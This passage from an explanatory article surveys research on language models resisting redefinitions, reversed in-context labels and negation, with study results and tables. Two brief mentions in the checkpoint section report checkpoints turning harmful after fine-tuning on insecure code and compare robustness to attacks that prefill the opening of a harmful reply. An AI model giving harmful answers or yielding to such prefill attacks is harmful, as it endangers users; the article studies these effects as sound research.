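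A prompt that redefines a constant allows at least three readings. The user may be stipulating a new meaning for a symbol, describing an imaginary world with different mathematics or physics, or making a mistake. The scoring accepts only answers that use the new value in the usual formula. If the question is about the actual Earth, a capable model that keeps the real value for that reason would count as anchored, while a weaker model that mechanically substitutes the new value would score a point.

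Ambiguity might explain some of the rise in anchoring among better models, since the rise appeared mainly on the hard questions, many of which are about physical objects. It can't explain all of it, because one hard question asks for the product of 1 + i and 1 − i, which depends only on what *i* means. If the prompt sets *i* to 1, the answer is 0, and a model that replies 2 has ignored the instruction. Ambiguity also explains little about Redefine, where the crowd workers all chose the official answers. Stringli and colleagues rely on that earlier agreement and did not test people on their own questions, which are often much harder to interpret than a request for the first digit of π.

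Some models refused to accept the redefinition. Stringli and colleagues counted these refusals as a share of the completely wrong answers, which were neither correct nor anchored. When models answered freely without examples, refusals made up 56% of these answers for Llama 8B, 39% for 70B and 1% for 405B. The researchers interpret the drop as false confidence in larger models. But a larger model may also be better at recognising a harmless exercise, and in the Mistral family the refusal rate for free answers did not fall with size.

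Refusals don't explain why the largest Llama model anchors more often. When Stringli and colleagues excluded refusals from the hardest swapped questions, the share of anchored answers rose from 20% to 27% for Llama 8B and from 53% to 57% for Llama 405B, so the gap remained large.

Refusing a redefinition can be a strength, since someone might use a false definition to mislead a model, but a model that refuses every redefinition is useless for hypothetical problems. Whether a model should accept one depends on what the user wants, so a fair test has to make that clear.

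A prompt can rule out the usual meaning by stating that the new one is deliberate and by asking about the symbol instead of the world. For example, a user could write, "For this exercise, π stands for 462. I know its usual value. What is the first digit of the number it stands for?" No sensible reading of this prompt makes 3 the right answer. Solved examples also show what the user expects. They raised PaLM's score on Redefine, and in the Llama family they reduced the share of completely wrong answers that were refusals to between 0 and 2%.

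As a matched control, the tester could ask the same question about an unused symbol, such as *k* set to 462. If a model succeeds with *k* and fails with π, the usual value of π is the likely cause. Units and program code also avoid much of the ambiguity, because people set them by convention. That may be one reason models anchored less on units. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, anchored on 5 of 15 hard questions when constants took unrealistic values and on none of 16 when units did. Stringli and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that calculations seldom use the standard values of units explicitly.

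### Redefinitions under longer thinking

A model that writes out its thoughts can restate the new definition before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether this helps by running nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how much the models thought with instructions such as "think harder", along with token budgets for Claude and built-in effort settings for the OpenAI models.

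With more thinking, most scores stayed flat or rose. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the two OpenAI models stayed about the same. All three improved on Resisting Correction. The clearest exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it started to think, but further thinking didn't lower its score again. Gema and colleagues could not switch thinking off in the OpenAI models, so a flat trend for those models shows only that a lot of thinking worked about as well as a little.

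They did find new tasks on which longer thinking reduced accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90% as it thought for longer. These errors come from irrelevant information in the prompt, whereas those in Redefine come from the model's training. Longer thinking seems to help a model keep to a new definition more often than it reinforces the old one.

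In the earlier test by Stringli and colleagues, switching on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced anchored answers only slightly, and only in some cases. The constants in that test were more ambiguous than the symbols in Redefine, so a model could have reasoned carefully and still used the Earth's usual size.

A related problem appears when models check a definition instead of applying one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions of technical terms that the researchers had falsified, for instance by removing information. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning models filling the gap with prior knowledge, while the others took the text more literally. Some reasoning traces mentioned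 the problem and then dismissed it. The 78 cases cover disagreements in only one direction, so they don't show that reasoning models were worse overall. All the models missed another 69 falsified definitions.

### How a later sentence can undo a redefinition

After redefining a word, a user may write text that doesn't fit the new meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this case in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They took 30 common nouns, verbs and adjectives and formed all 870 ordered pairs, such as "letter" and "mouse". They instructed the model to interpret the first word as if it were the second and to answer questions on that basis, then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray".

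On its own, the instruction worked well. Averaged over all pairs, the probability of the instructed word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0 to 59%, while that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18 to 2%. The ordinary word started at only 18% because many other words can also complete the sentence. Some of the rise may come from merely mentioning the word, since both words became more likely even in sentences where the redefinition didn't apply. But this can't explain why the ordinary word became less likely.

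Goworek and Dubossarsky then added a sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, without explaining why it was there. Its effect depended on how it used the words.

| Instruction | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Preference flips from "letter" back to "mouse" |
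| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Preference flips from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but the preference doesn't flip |

The example sentences in the table are shortened from the real ones. In the second row, an ordinary remark about a mouse undid an explicit instruction. The fourth row is evidence against the model simply repeating the word it had read last, since "mouse" became less likely after a sentence that contained it. The added sentence also had little effect without an instruction, making the ordinary word only about 5 points more likely.

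Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the instruction and the later usage as two pieces of evidence about what a word means. In terms of the odds arithmetic from the first section, the instruction gives a large likelihood ratio in favour of the new meaning, and a sentence that uses the old word in the old way gives one against it. This behaviour isn't obviously a mistake, because a writer who says that "letter" now means mouse and then calls the animal a mouse has broken the new rule.

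The researchers tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs, and the results held. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the study can't show whether larger or newer models follow a redefinition more reliably. They also measured only the probability of the next word. A model allowed to reason before answering could notice the inconsistency and ask the user which meaning was intended.

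## Reversed labels in the prompt

A user can give a word a new meaning without stating a rule, by showing the model examples that use the word that way. Learning a task from solved examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning*. The model's weights stay the same, and it continues the pattern in the examples.

Correctly labelled examples are a poor test of how much a model learns from them. A model given film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" might work out the rule from the examples, or it might recognise a sentiment task and rely on what it already knows about those two words. Reversing every label shows which it did, because only a model that has learned from the examples will call a glowing review "negative".

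### One reversed prompt

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, print a short prompt made from SST-2, a standard set of film-review snippets. This is the same prompt with its labels reversed:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| show us a good time | negative |
| as dumb and cheesy | positive |
| it's a charming and often affecting journey | (the model answers) |

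The frequent answer is "positive". The correct answer is "negative", because the examples attach that label to praise.

Two reversed examples might be labelling mistakes, but a longer run is unlikely to be. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one that the labels have their usual meanings, and that whoever wrote the labels follows the chosen rule 95% of the time. Each reversed example then favours the reversed rule by 19 to 1. Four examples favour it by about 130,000 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the prior, but five favour it by about 2.5 million to 1, so an ideal reasoner would switch after the fifth.

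Language models are usually slow to adopt reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues tested a model on financial news with reversed labels, and it needed far more examples to adopt them than to adopt an unusual persona. Their equation for adding up evidence still predicted the model's behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data.

### Which models followed the reversal

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), reports the best-known version of the test. They used five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex (OpenAI's code-trained models), PaLM, and Flan-PaLM (PaLM after instruction tuning). The tasks included classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and spotting duplicate questions. Each prompt held 16 examples per label, and each dataset supplied 100 test questions. The researchers reversed a growing share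 of the example labels, from none to all.

Scoring used the original labels, so low accuracy means that a model followed the reversed labels in the prompt. A model that followed them perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversal on roughly three quarters of the questions. PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models barely changed their answers, and their accuracy seldom fell below 50%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

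That conclusion has several caveats. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy only fell to chance, and the researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so their order by size is an assumption. On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, even the small models followed the reversed labels. The researchers don't know why, but the models' prior may be weaker there because few texts label sentences that way.

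As a matched control, a second experiment replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so models still had to learn a rule but had no usual meaning to overcome. On SST-2, text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, did 74 percentage points better with arbitrary labels than with reversed ones. Since it could learn a rule from examples, the usual meanings of the labels must account for most of its failure on reversed labels.

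With arbitrary labels, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the matching PaLM by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, Flan-PaLM did not beat chance at any size, while PaLM did. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened the reliance on ordinary label meanings even more. This can't be true of every kind of post-training, because text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and still followed reversed labels. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the cleaner comparison because the researchers could not tell how else InstructGPT differed from GPT-3.

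### Small models with more examples

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the division between large and small models. They tested Llama and Falcon models with 7 billion or more parameters on nine tasks, using every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They recorded probabilities as well as answers.

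Small models partly learned the reversed labels. But at every size, predictions levelled off at a lower certainty than with ordinary labels, so more examples seemed unlikely to close the gap. Increasing model size did not reliably close it either. Between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the gap in entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability) shrank from 0.52 to 0.17 on SST-2 but grew from 0.75 to 1.00 on a news-topic task. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped when there were few examples but made no difference once there were more.

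The order of the examples also mattered, although it makes no difference in the odds arithmetic above. When the labels switched from ordinary to reversed halfway through the prompt, or vice versa, models favoured whichever rule came last, even after equal numbers of examples of each.

Other results are also evidence against a size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn reversed labels, including some that were not transformers. Size may still affect how much a model follows reversed labels. Shi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama models with 16 examples per prompt, and the larger models followed reversed labels more. The effect was similar or stronger in base models, which is consistent with the Flan-PaLM result.

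Shi and colleagues regard this as a weakness of large models. In their simplified mathematical models, a small network keeps only the most important features of its input, while a large one also covers minor features and is more affected by noise. If the reversed labels are mistakes or an attack, a model that ignores them is more robust. But noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, and text-davinci-002 scored far below that, so it must have learned the reversed rule.

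### Training on arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning can make a model less likely to follow the examples in a prompt, because the training prompts usually state the task and use labels with their ordinary meanings, so the model can often answer correctly without learning from the examples. *Symbol tuning* removes this shortcut. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, deleting the instructions and replacing the labels with about 30,000 arbitrary words, numbers and strings of letters, so that the model could find the right label only by using the examples.

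This training contained no reversed labels, but the share of answers that followed reversed labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion model and 34.0 in the 540-billion model. These increases brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM or slightly above it.

Symbol tuning only partly solved the problem. The tuned models clearly followed the reversed labels on some test datasets, but their average accuracy across all of them was still not significantly better than guessing. With ordinary labels and instructions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6% after tuning, while that of the larger models rose slightly.

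The researchers also mixed the two kinds of training data in different proportions. The more symbol-tuning data the mixture contained, the better the models followed reversed labels. Post-training therefore strengthens the prior's influence when it rewards answers that a model can reach from label meanings alone, and weakens that influence when it rewards close reading of the examples.

Training directly on the reversed task also works. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "no" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "yes" when it did not. Examples in the prompt alone helped little, but fine-tuning helped a lot, especially when combined with examples.

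### An override rate of exactly zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters each, between one and eight reversed examples on eight tasks. The models' "semantic override rate" was zero in every condition. The paper concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

The zero follows from the definition. Write y\* for an item's true label, φ(y\*) for the label the reversal assigns to it, and f for the model's answer. The metric is

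override rate = P(f = y\* and f = φ(y\*))

For a positive review, y\* is "positive" and φ(y\*) is "negative", and no single answer can be both. A model would score zero whether it followed the reversal perfectly, ignored it, or picked labels at random. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the 2023 finding or any other finding about reversed labels.

The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. SST-2 has two labels, so subtracting accuracy from 100% gives the share of answers that followed the reversal.

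| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

With eight examples, the base Llama model followed the reversal more than half the time. The shares of answers that followed the reversal were still rising when the experiment stopped at eight examples; Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32. The Gemma models showed no steady trend with size. Instruction tuning again seems to have made the usual labels harder to override, since the base Llama model followed the reversal more than its tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks.

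Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, which the examples then contradicted. A model that labeled a good review positive was following that instruction, which may explain some of the apparent resistance to the reversed labels.

### Checkpoints that switch back and forth

All these experiments used finished models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They used checkpoints released by the developers of two model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Each of their six prompting tests had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

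| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Reviews with reversed labels | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive | Equations whose solution is always 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy | Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
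| Intuitive | None | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Persona | 90 to 102 biographical facts, such as the name of Hitler's dog | Who is your doctor? | None in particular | Hitler's doctor |

Scores changed most sharply on the successive-answer test, where OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Within about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of its training up to that point, it switched from doing the arithmetic to counting upwards and back again. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping".

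The reversed-label test used eight sentiment and topic datasets, with 24 to 100 examples per prompt. With ordinary labels, accuracy stayed between 80 and 100% throughout pretraining, according to an earlier blog version of the study. With reversed labels, the models switched repeatedly between following the examples and using the labels' usual meanings. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the small models never got above 50%, while the large ones often followed the reversal. Wen and colleagues suspect that long reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad" that trigger the usual label. IMDB prompts also had the fewest examples, which may have contributed to the small models' low accuracy.

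The examples in the truthy test were claims such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", where what is true and what sounds true agree. The test claims were surprising truths, such as the one about Mercury, and misconceptions of the kind in TruthfulQA, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that had learned only what sounds true would get these wrong. Both model families moved back and forth here too, so more pretraining did not steadily improve their ability to tell truth from plausibility. Ignorance could explain a low score at one checkpoint, but it probably doesn't explain the swings, because a model is unlikely to forget a whole set of facts and soon recover them.

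On the intuitive questions, OLMo3-32B started switching away from the tempting answer only after a lot of training, and the 7-billion-parameter model mostly stayed with it on two of the three puzzle types. On the persona test, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the doctor's name, varied between 20 and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints.

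Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, or on distances from an unnamed city, and then asked what the function or city was. Success again depended on the checkpoint. After fine-tuning on insecure code, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely.

Fully trained models can also wrongly repeat an answer that appears often in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when every example had the same label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 42% with seven examples to 0% with eight.

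### Why the switching happens

Noisy measurement is a poor explanation for the swings. The same models had stable scores on ten ordinary datasets. The swings also appeared when Wen and colleagues measured the difference in probability between the correct and tempting answers, so they don't come from small changes pushing an answer past a threshold. A single further training step had almost no effect, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

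Wen and colleagues propose that general methods and shallow habits compete for the network's limited capacity, and that which one prevails depends on the text in each stretch of training. In a preliminary experiment supporting this, they continued training OLMo3-32B on different text. The successive-answer score was unstable with random text, stayed high with text selected from stretches that had favoured arithmetic, and stayed low with text from stretches that had favoured the counting pattern. This shows that the choice of data affects the score, but it doesn't establish that limited capacity is the reason.

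### What final checkpoints can show about scale

A model's ability to follow reversed labels may fluctuate during training, so comparing two models only at their final checkpoints can be misleading. Suppose a large model follows reversed labels at 70% of its checkpoints and a small one at 40%, independently of each other. If we compared one checkpoint of each, the large model would be ahead 42% of the time, the two would tie 46% of the time, and the small model would be ahead 12% of the time. A single comparison would therefore miss the large model's advantage 58% of the time.

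This problem affects the 2023 study less than it would a single comparison, because the study averaged over several datasets and found similar trends in several model families. Wen and colleagues found that checkpoints that did well on one reversed-label dataset often did badly on another, so averaging should cancel some of the variation between checkpoints. It would cancel less in larger models, whose results on different datasets moved together more. The result for any one model, such as the largest GPT-3 staying at chance, is much weaker evidence than the overall trends.

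In tests by Wen and colleagues, larger models and models trained for longer gave the correct answer more often. But larger models had no advantage over smaller ones trained with the same amount of computation. Training OLMo3-32B takes more than four times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter version on the same number of tokens, so a gap between their final checkpoints may reflect the extra computation as much as size.

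The last checkpoint isn't always the best one to build on. Wen and colleagues picked an OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same post-training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful reply, at 53% against 21%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final pretraining checkpoint.

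Outsiders can rarely check for such swings, because doing so requires checkpoints from partway through training. OLMo3's developers released hundreds of these and Apertus's developers released more than 40, but the GPT-3 and PaLM results come only from finished models.

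## Negated questions

The frequent answer to a negated question is the one that would be correct without the negation. For example, "birds can" and "birds cannot" differ only by "not" but need different continuations. A model that has read many sentences about flying birds strongly associates "birds" with "fly", and it has to override that association to complete "birds cannot" correctly.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) cites an estimate that about 25% of English sentences contain a negation. But people seldom mention any particular thing that birds can't do, because there are endless such things. For most facts, the most similar sentence in the training data will therefore be affirmative.

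Unlike a redefinition, which supplies a replacement for the usual answer, the word "not" only rules an answer out, so the model still has to find another.

### The first probes

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added negations to fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the models' guesses with and without them. BERT-large, an early model with 336 million parameters, ranked "fly" first after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", and gave it slightly more probability after "cannot". On the largest group of facts, BERT-large's first guess stayed the same in 45% of pairs on average, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

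A changed guess could also be a good prediction of the next word without answering the question. When a sentence began by saying what a country's capital is not, the top guesses were words such as "listed" and "known", which is how people continue such sentences.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models failed because negated sentences are rare in training text. They then trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly, whether positive or negative. Because the problem was not specific to negation, this result does not clearly count against rarity as the cause. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, the model classified new ones perfectly.

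### NeQA

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. It was one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize. Some questions come from Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences, and Zhang and colleagues made the rest by applying rules to an existing set of questions. The rules could negate a verb ("is" became "isn't"), a conjunction ("because" became "not because") or an adjective ("able" became "unable"), or add an instruction to choose the wrong answer. The original answer then became the wrong option. For example, "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of" has the options "force" and "speed", and "speed" is correct.

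The rules produced a few dubious items. One question is which of "barrister" and "lawyer" is not Maurice Joly's profession, and the official answer is "barrister", although every barrister is a lawyer. Such items must be uncommon, since the contest's crowd workers agreed with every official NeQA answer they checked.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3, a post-trained series of GPT-3 models, and models from Cohere and AI21 Labs. They used only 100 questions, from a subset on which larger models clearly outperformed smaller ones when the negation was absent. They chose this subset to make the trends easier to see, so the trends are probably steeper than on the full set. The table shows accuracy for four sizes of GPT-3 and for three successive post-trained versions of the largest size.

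| Prompt | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest | Post-trained, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| With a hint | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% | 49% | 88% | 86% |
| With solved examples | 51% | 55% | 51% | 22% | 9% | 79% | 80% |
| With solved examples and reasoning | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% | 89% | 98% | 98% |

GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with the bare question, U-shaped scaling with the hint and steady improvement with worked reasoning. More helpful prompts also tended to shift the other model families from inverse towards positive scaling. With worked reasoning, the AI21 models improved only from 49% to 51%, a difference too small to be meaningful on 100 questions.

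Adding solved examples without reasoning to the prompt made some models much worse. Version 1 scored 9%. It gave the answer to the original question the other 91% of the time, even though every example showed a negated question with its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model the format of the task without teaching it to reverse its answers.

### Why knowing more can lower the score

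Zhang and colleagues explain the trends by splitting the task into answering the original question and handling the negation. Let q be the chance that the model would choose the right option without the negation, and n the chance that it reverses its choice because of the negation. With two options, it can be correct in two ways. It can know the original answer and reverse it, or it can get the original wrong and fail to reverse it, in which case the mistakes cancel out. If the two chances are independent,

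accuracy = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n)

Suppose a model answers a fraction q of the original questions correctly and applies the negation a fraction n of the time. If n is 0.2 and q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy on the negated questions falls from 0.44 to 0.26, because the model usually ignores the negation and now gives the original answer more often. If q and n are both 0.9, accuracy is 0.82.

The same formula can be written as

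accuracy = ½ + 2(q − ½)(n − ½)

This form makes it easier to see that learning more about the original questions raises the model's score only if n is above one half, and lowers it if n is below one half.

In the experiments, q rose fairly steadily with model size, while n stayed low and then jumped. A model family shows inverse scaling if all its models are too small for the jump, and a U-shape if its models span the jump. If even its smallest model is past the jump, the family improves steadily with size. Better prompts and post-training moved the jump to smaller models.

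To estimate n, the researchers tested whether a model could tell a negated question from the original. This estimate works well for the largest GPT-3, which was close to chance at telling them apart. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 27% on NeQA, and the model scored 33%. The estimate works less well for version 3 of the post-trained model, which told the questions apart 99% of the time and answered 95% of the originals correctly. The formula predicts 93%, but the model scored 71%, which implies that it took the negation into account in only about 73% of its answers. A model can therefore recognise a negated question and still answer the original one. Zhang and colleagues intend the formula to explain the direction of the trends rather than predict exact scores.

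A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the rarity of negation matters. GPT-2 models of different sizes were fine-tuned on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good", which was negated in a small share of examples. After one pass through the data, larger models did worse than smaller ones on negated sentences when 0.01% of the training examples were negated. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% larger models did better.

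Extra training on negation can help small models too. Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most 355 million parameters, to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, or to detect whether they had reversed the next sentence's polarity. This improved accuracy by 1.8 to 9.1% on a set of reading questions about negation. They didn't train any larger models this way.

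### What instruction tuning changed

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) compared older models on several kinds of negation task. One task used 3,360 unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", with a list of wrong completions for each. The error score measures how much of the probability on a model's top guesses goes to words on that list, so lower is better. It was 0.083 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Larger size and instruction tuning were both associated with higher error scores here, although the score ignores wrong words that aren't on the list.

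Instruction tuning helped on most tasks where the model had to choose a label. In all the tasks in the next table except the first, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told that the task involves negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 50.1% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| SNLI with negation | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI with negation | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
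| RTE with negation | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| Negation of part of a sentence | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Negation with categories (MoNLI) | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

The exception, MoNLI, contains a conflict of its own. Someone who owns a dog must own an animal, but someone who doesn't own a dog may still own an animal, such as a cat. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT had learned the usual direction of this inference and applied it to negated sentences. MoNLI has only 200 examples, so the fall from 54% to 47% may be due to chance, but the paper quotes an explanation in which ChatGPT made the same mistake.

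The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Its GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, had already had some instruction tuning, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the later model's training data, which may have included similar tasks. ChatGPT did well on a small test of difficult examples, and Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

### Noticing a negation without obeying it

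Recent open models almost always react to a negation, but often too weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. One of the negated prompts was "An animal that cannot fly is a", which some models completed with "bird". The researchers compared each model's scores for two possible next words, one correct for each version of the prompt.

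Accuracy was 92 to 97% on the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% on the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right word in 95 to 98% of pairs. As in the odds example in the first section, the shift was often too small to change the model's answer. The 95 to 98% figure counts shifts of any size, so it shows only that the negation had some effect on the scores.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the failure to the later layers, where attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) promoted words associated with the subject. When they switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they measured accuracy on. In the two models they examined more closely, the middle layers had already built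 a representation of the negated idea. For example, "not gas" promoted "solid".

All six models had to answer with the next word, without thinking first. The results therefore apply to immediate answers from open models, and a frontier model that thinks first may behave differently.

### Finding another answer

When a question offers two options, a model can choose one by rejecting the other. An open question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" also requires it to come up with an alternative. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, measured these two steps separately. They took questions about facts, images and fictional families that a model had answered correctly, and asked them again with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

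| Model | Repeated the original answer | New answer was of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 95% |

The second column of figures covers only cases where the answer changed. Models that dropped "Madrid" nearly always named another city, so they rarely had trouble finding an alternative. The larger Gemma models repeated their answer less often, but both commercial models did so more often than the largest Gemma. The failure therefore isn't limited to small open models, although neither commercial model is among the strongest of late 2026.

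Some of this repetition may be sensible. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the question as a typing mistake. When Yoon and colleagues checked their questions, they told the judge not to reject any for being unusual in conversation. A prompt that explained why the user wanted a wrong answer would rule out a typing mistake.

However, a typing mistake doesn't obviously explain the pattern of errors. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, as one would expect if a strong prior outweighed the negation. They also tended to choose certain replacements, such as "Paris" for a capital city, and changed their answer less often when one of these was the answer they had to avoid.

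Ordinary fine-tuning made this second problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions with example answers, and the share of changed answers on similar questions rose from 58% to 97%. But the model had learned to replace one frequent answer with another, using a few stock replies. Its score for answer variety fell from 91% to 8%. When the original answer was itself the favourite, the model changed it only 19% of the time, down from 34%.

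Two methods that simply penalised the original answer made the model change its answer almost every time, but only about half of the new answers were of the right type. The proposed method strengthens the shift that a negation already produces in the model, and does so more when the model is confident of the original answer. It reached 97% on similar questions and 85% on other kinds, and at least 97% of the new answers were of the right type.

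### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

How a question is negated can change what it means in practice. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They asked some questions in two negated forms, one starting "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" and the other "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not". The gap was much wider for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.5% and 17.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.1% and 20.8%).

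These low scores are weak evidence that the models mishandle negation. Suppose someone tells you that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" Most people would take this as a request for agreement and say yes, but the official answer is no. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% with the "not" form. If answers were graded by the conversational reading, Sonnet would have scored 82.5%. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the "not" form is ambiguous and treat the "incorrect" form as the control.

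More generally, the researchers found that many models favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question, even when it contained no negation. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions where "yes" was correct and on those where "no" was. The researchers turned thinking off or set it as low as possible, so the results are for immediate answers.

Another way to deal with ambiguity is to state in the prompt how to interpret the negation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests this with default negation, a rule from logic programming under which a statement counts as false if nothing proves it. Models below the frontier still did not reliably follow the specified interpretation, because they had difficulty applying the rules.

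### "Should" and "should not"

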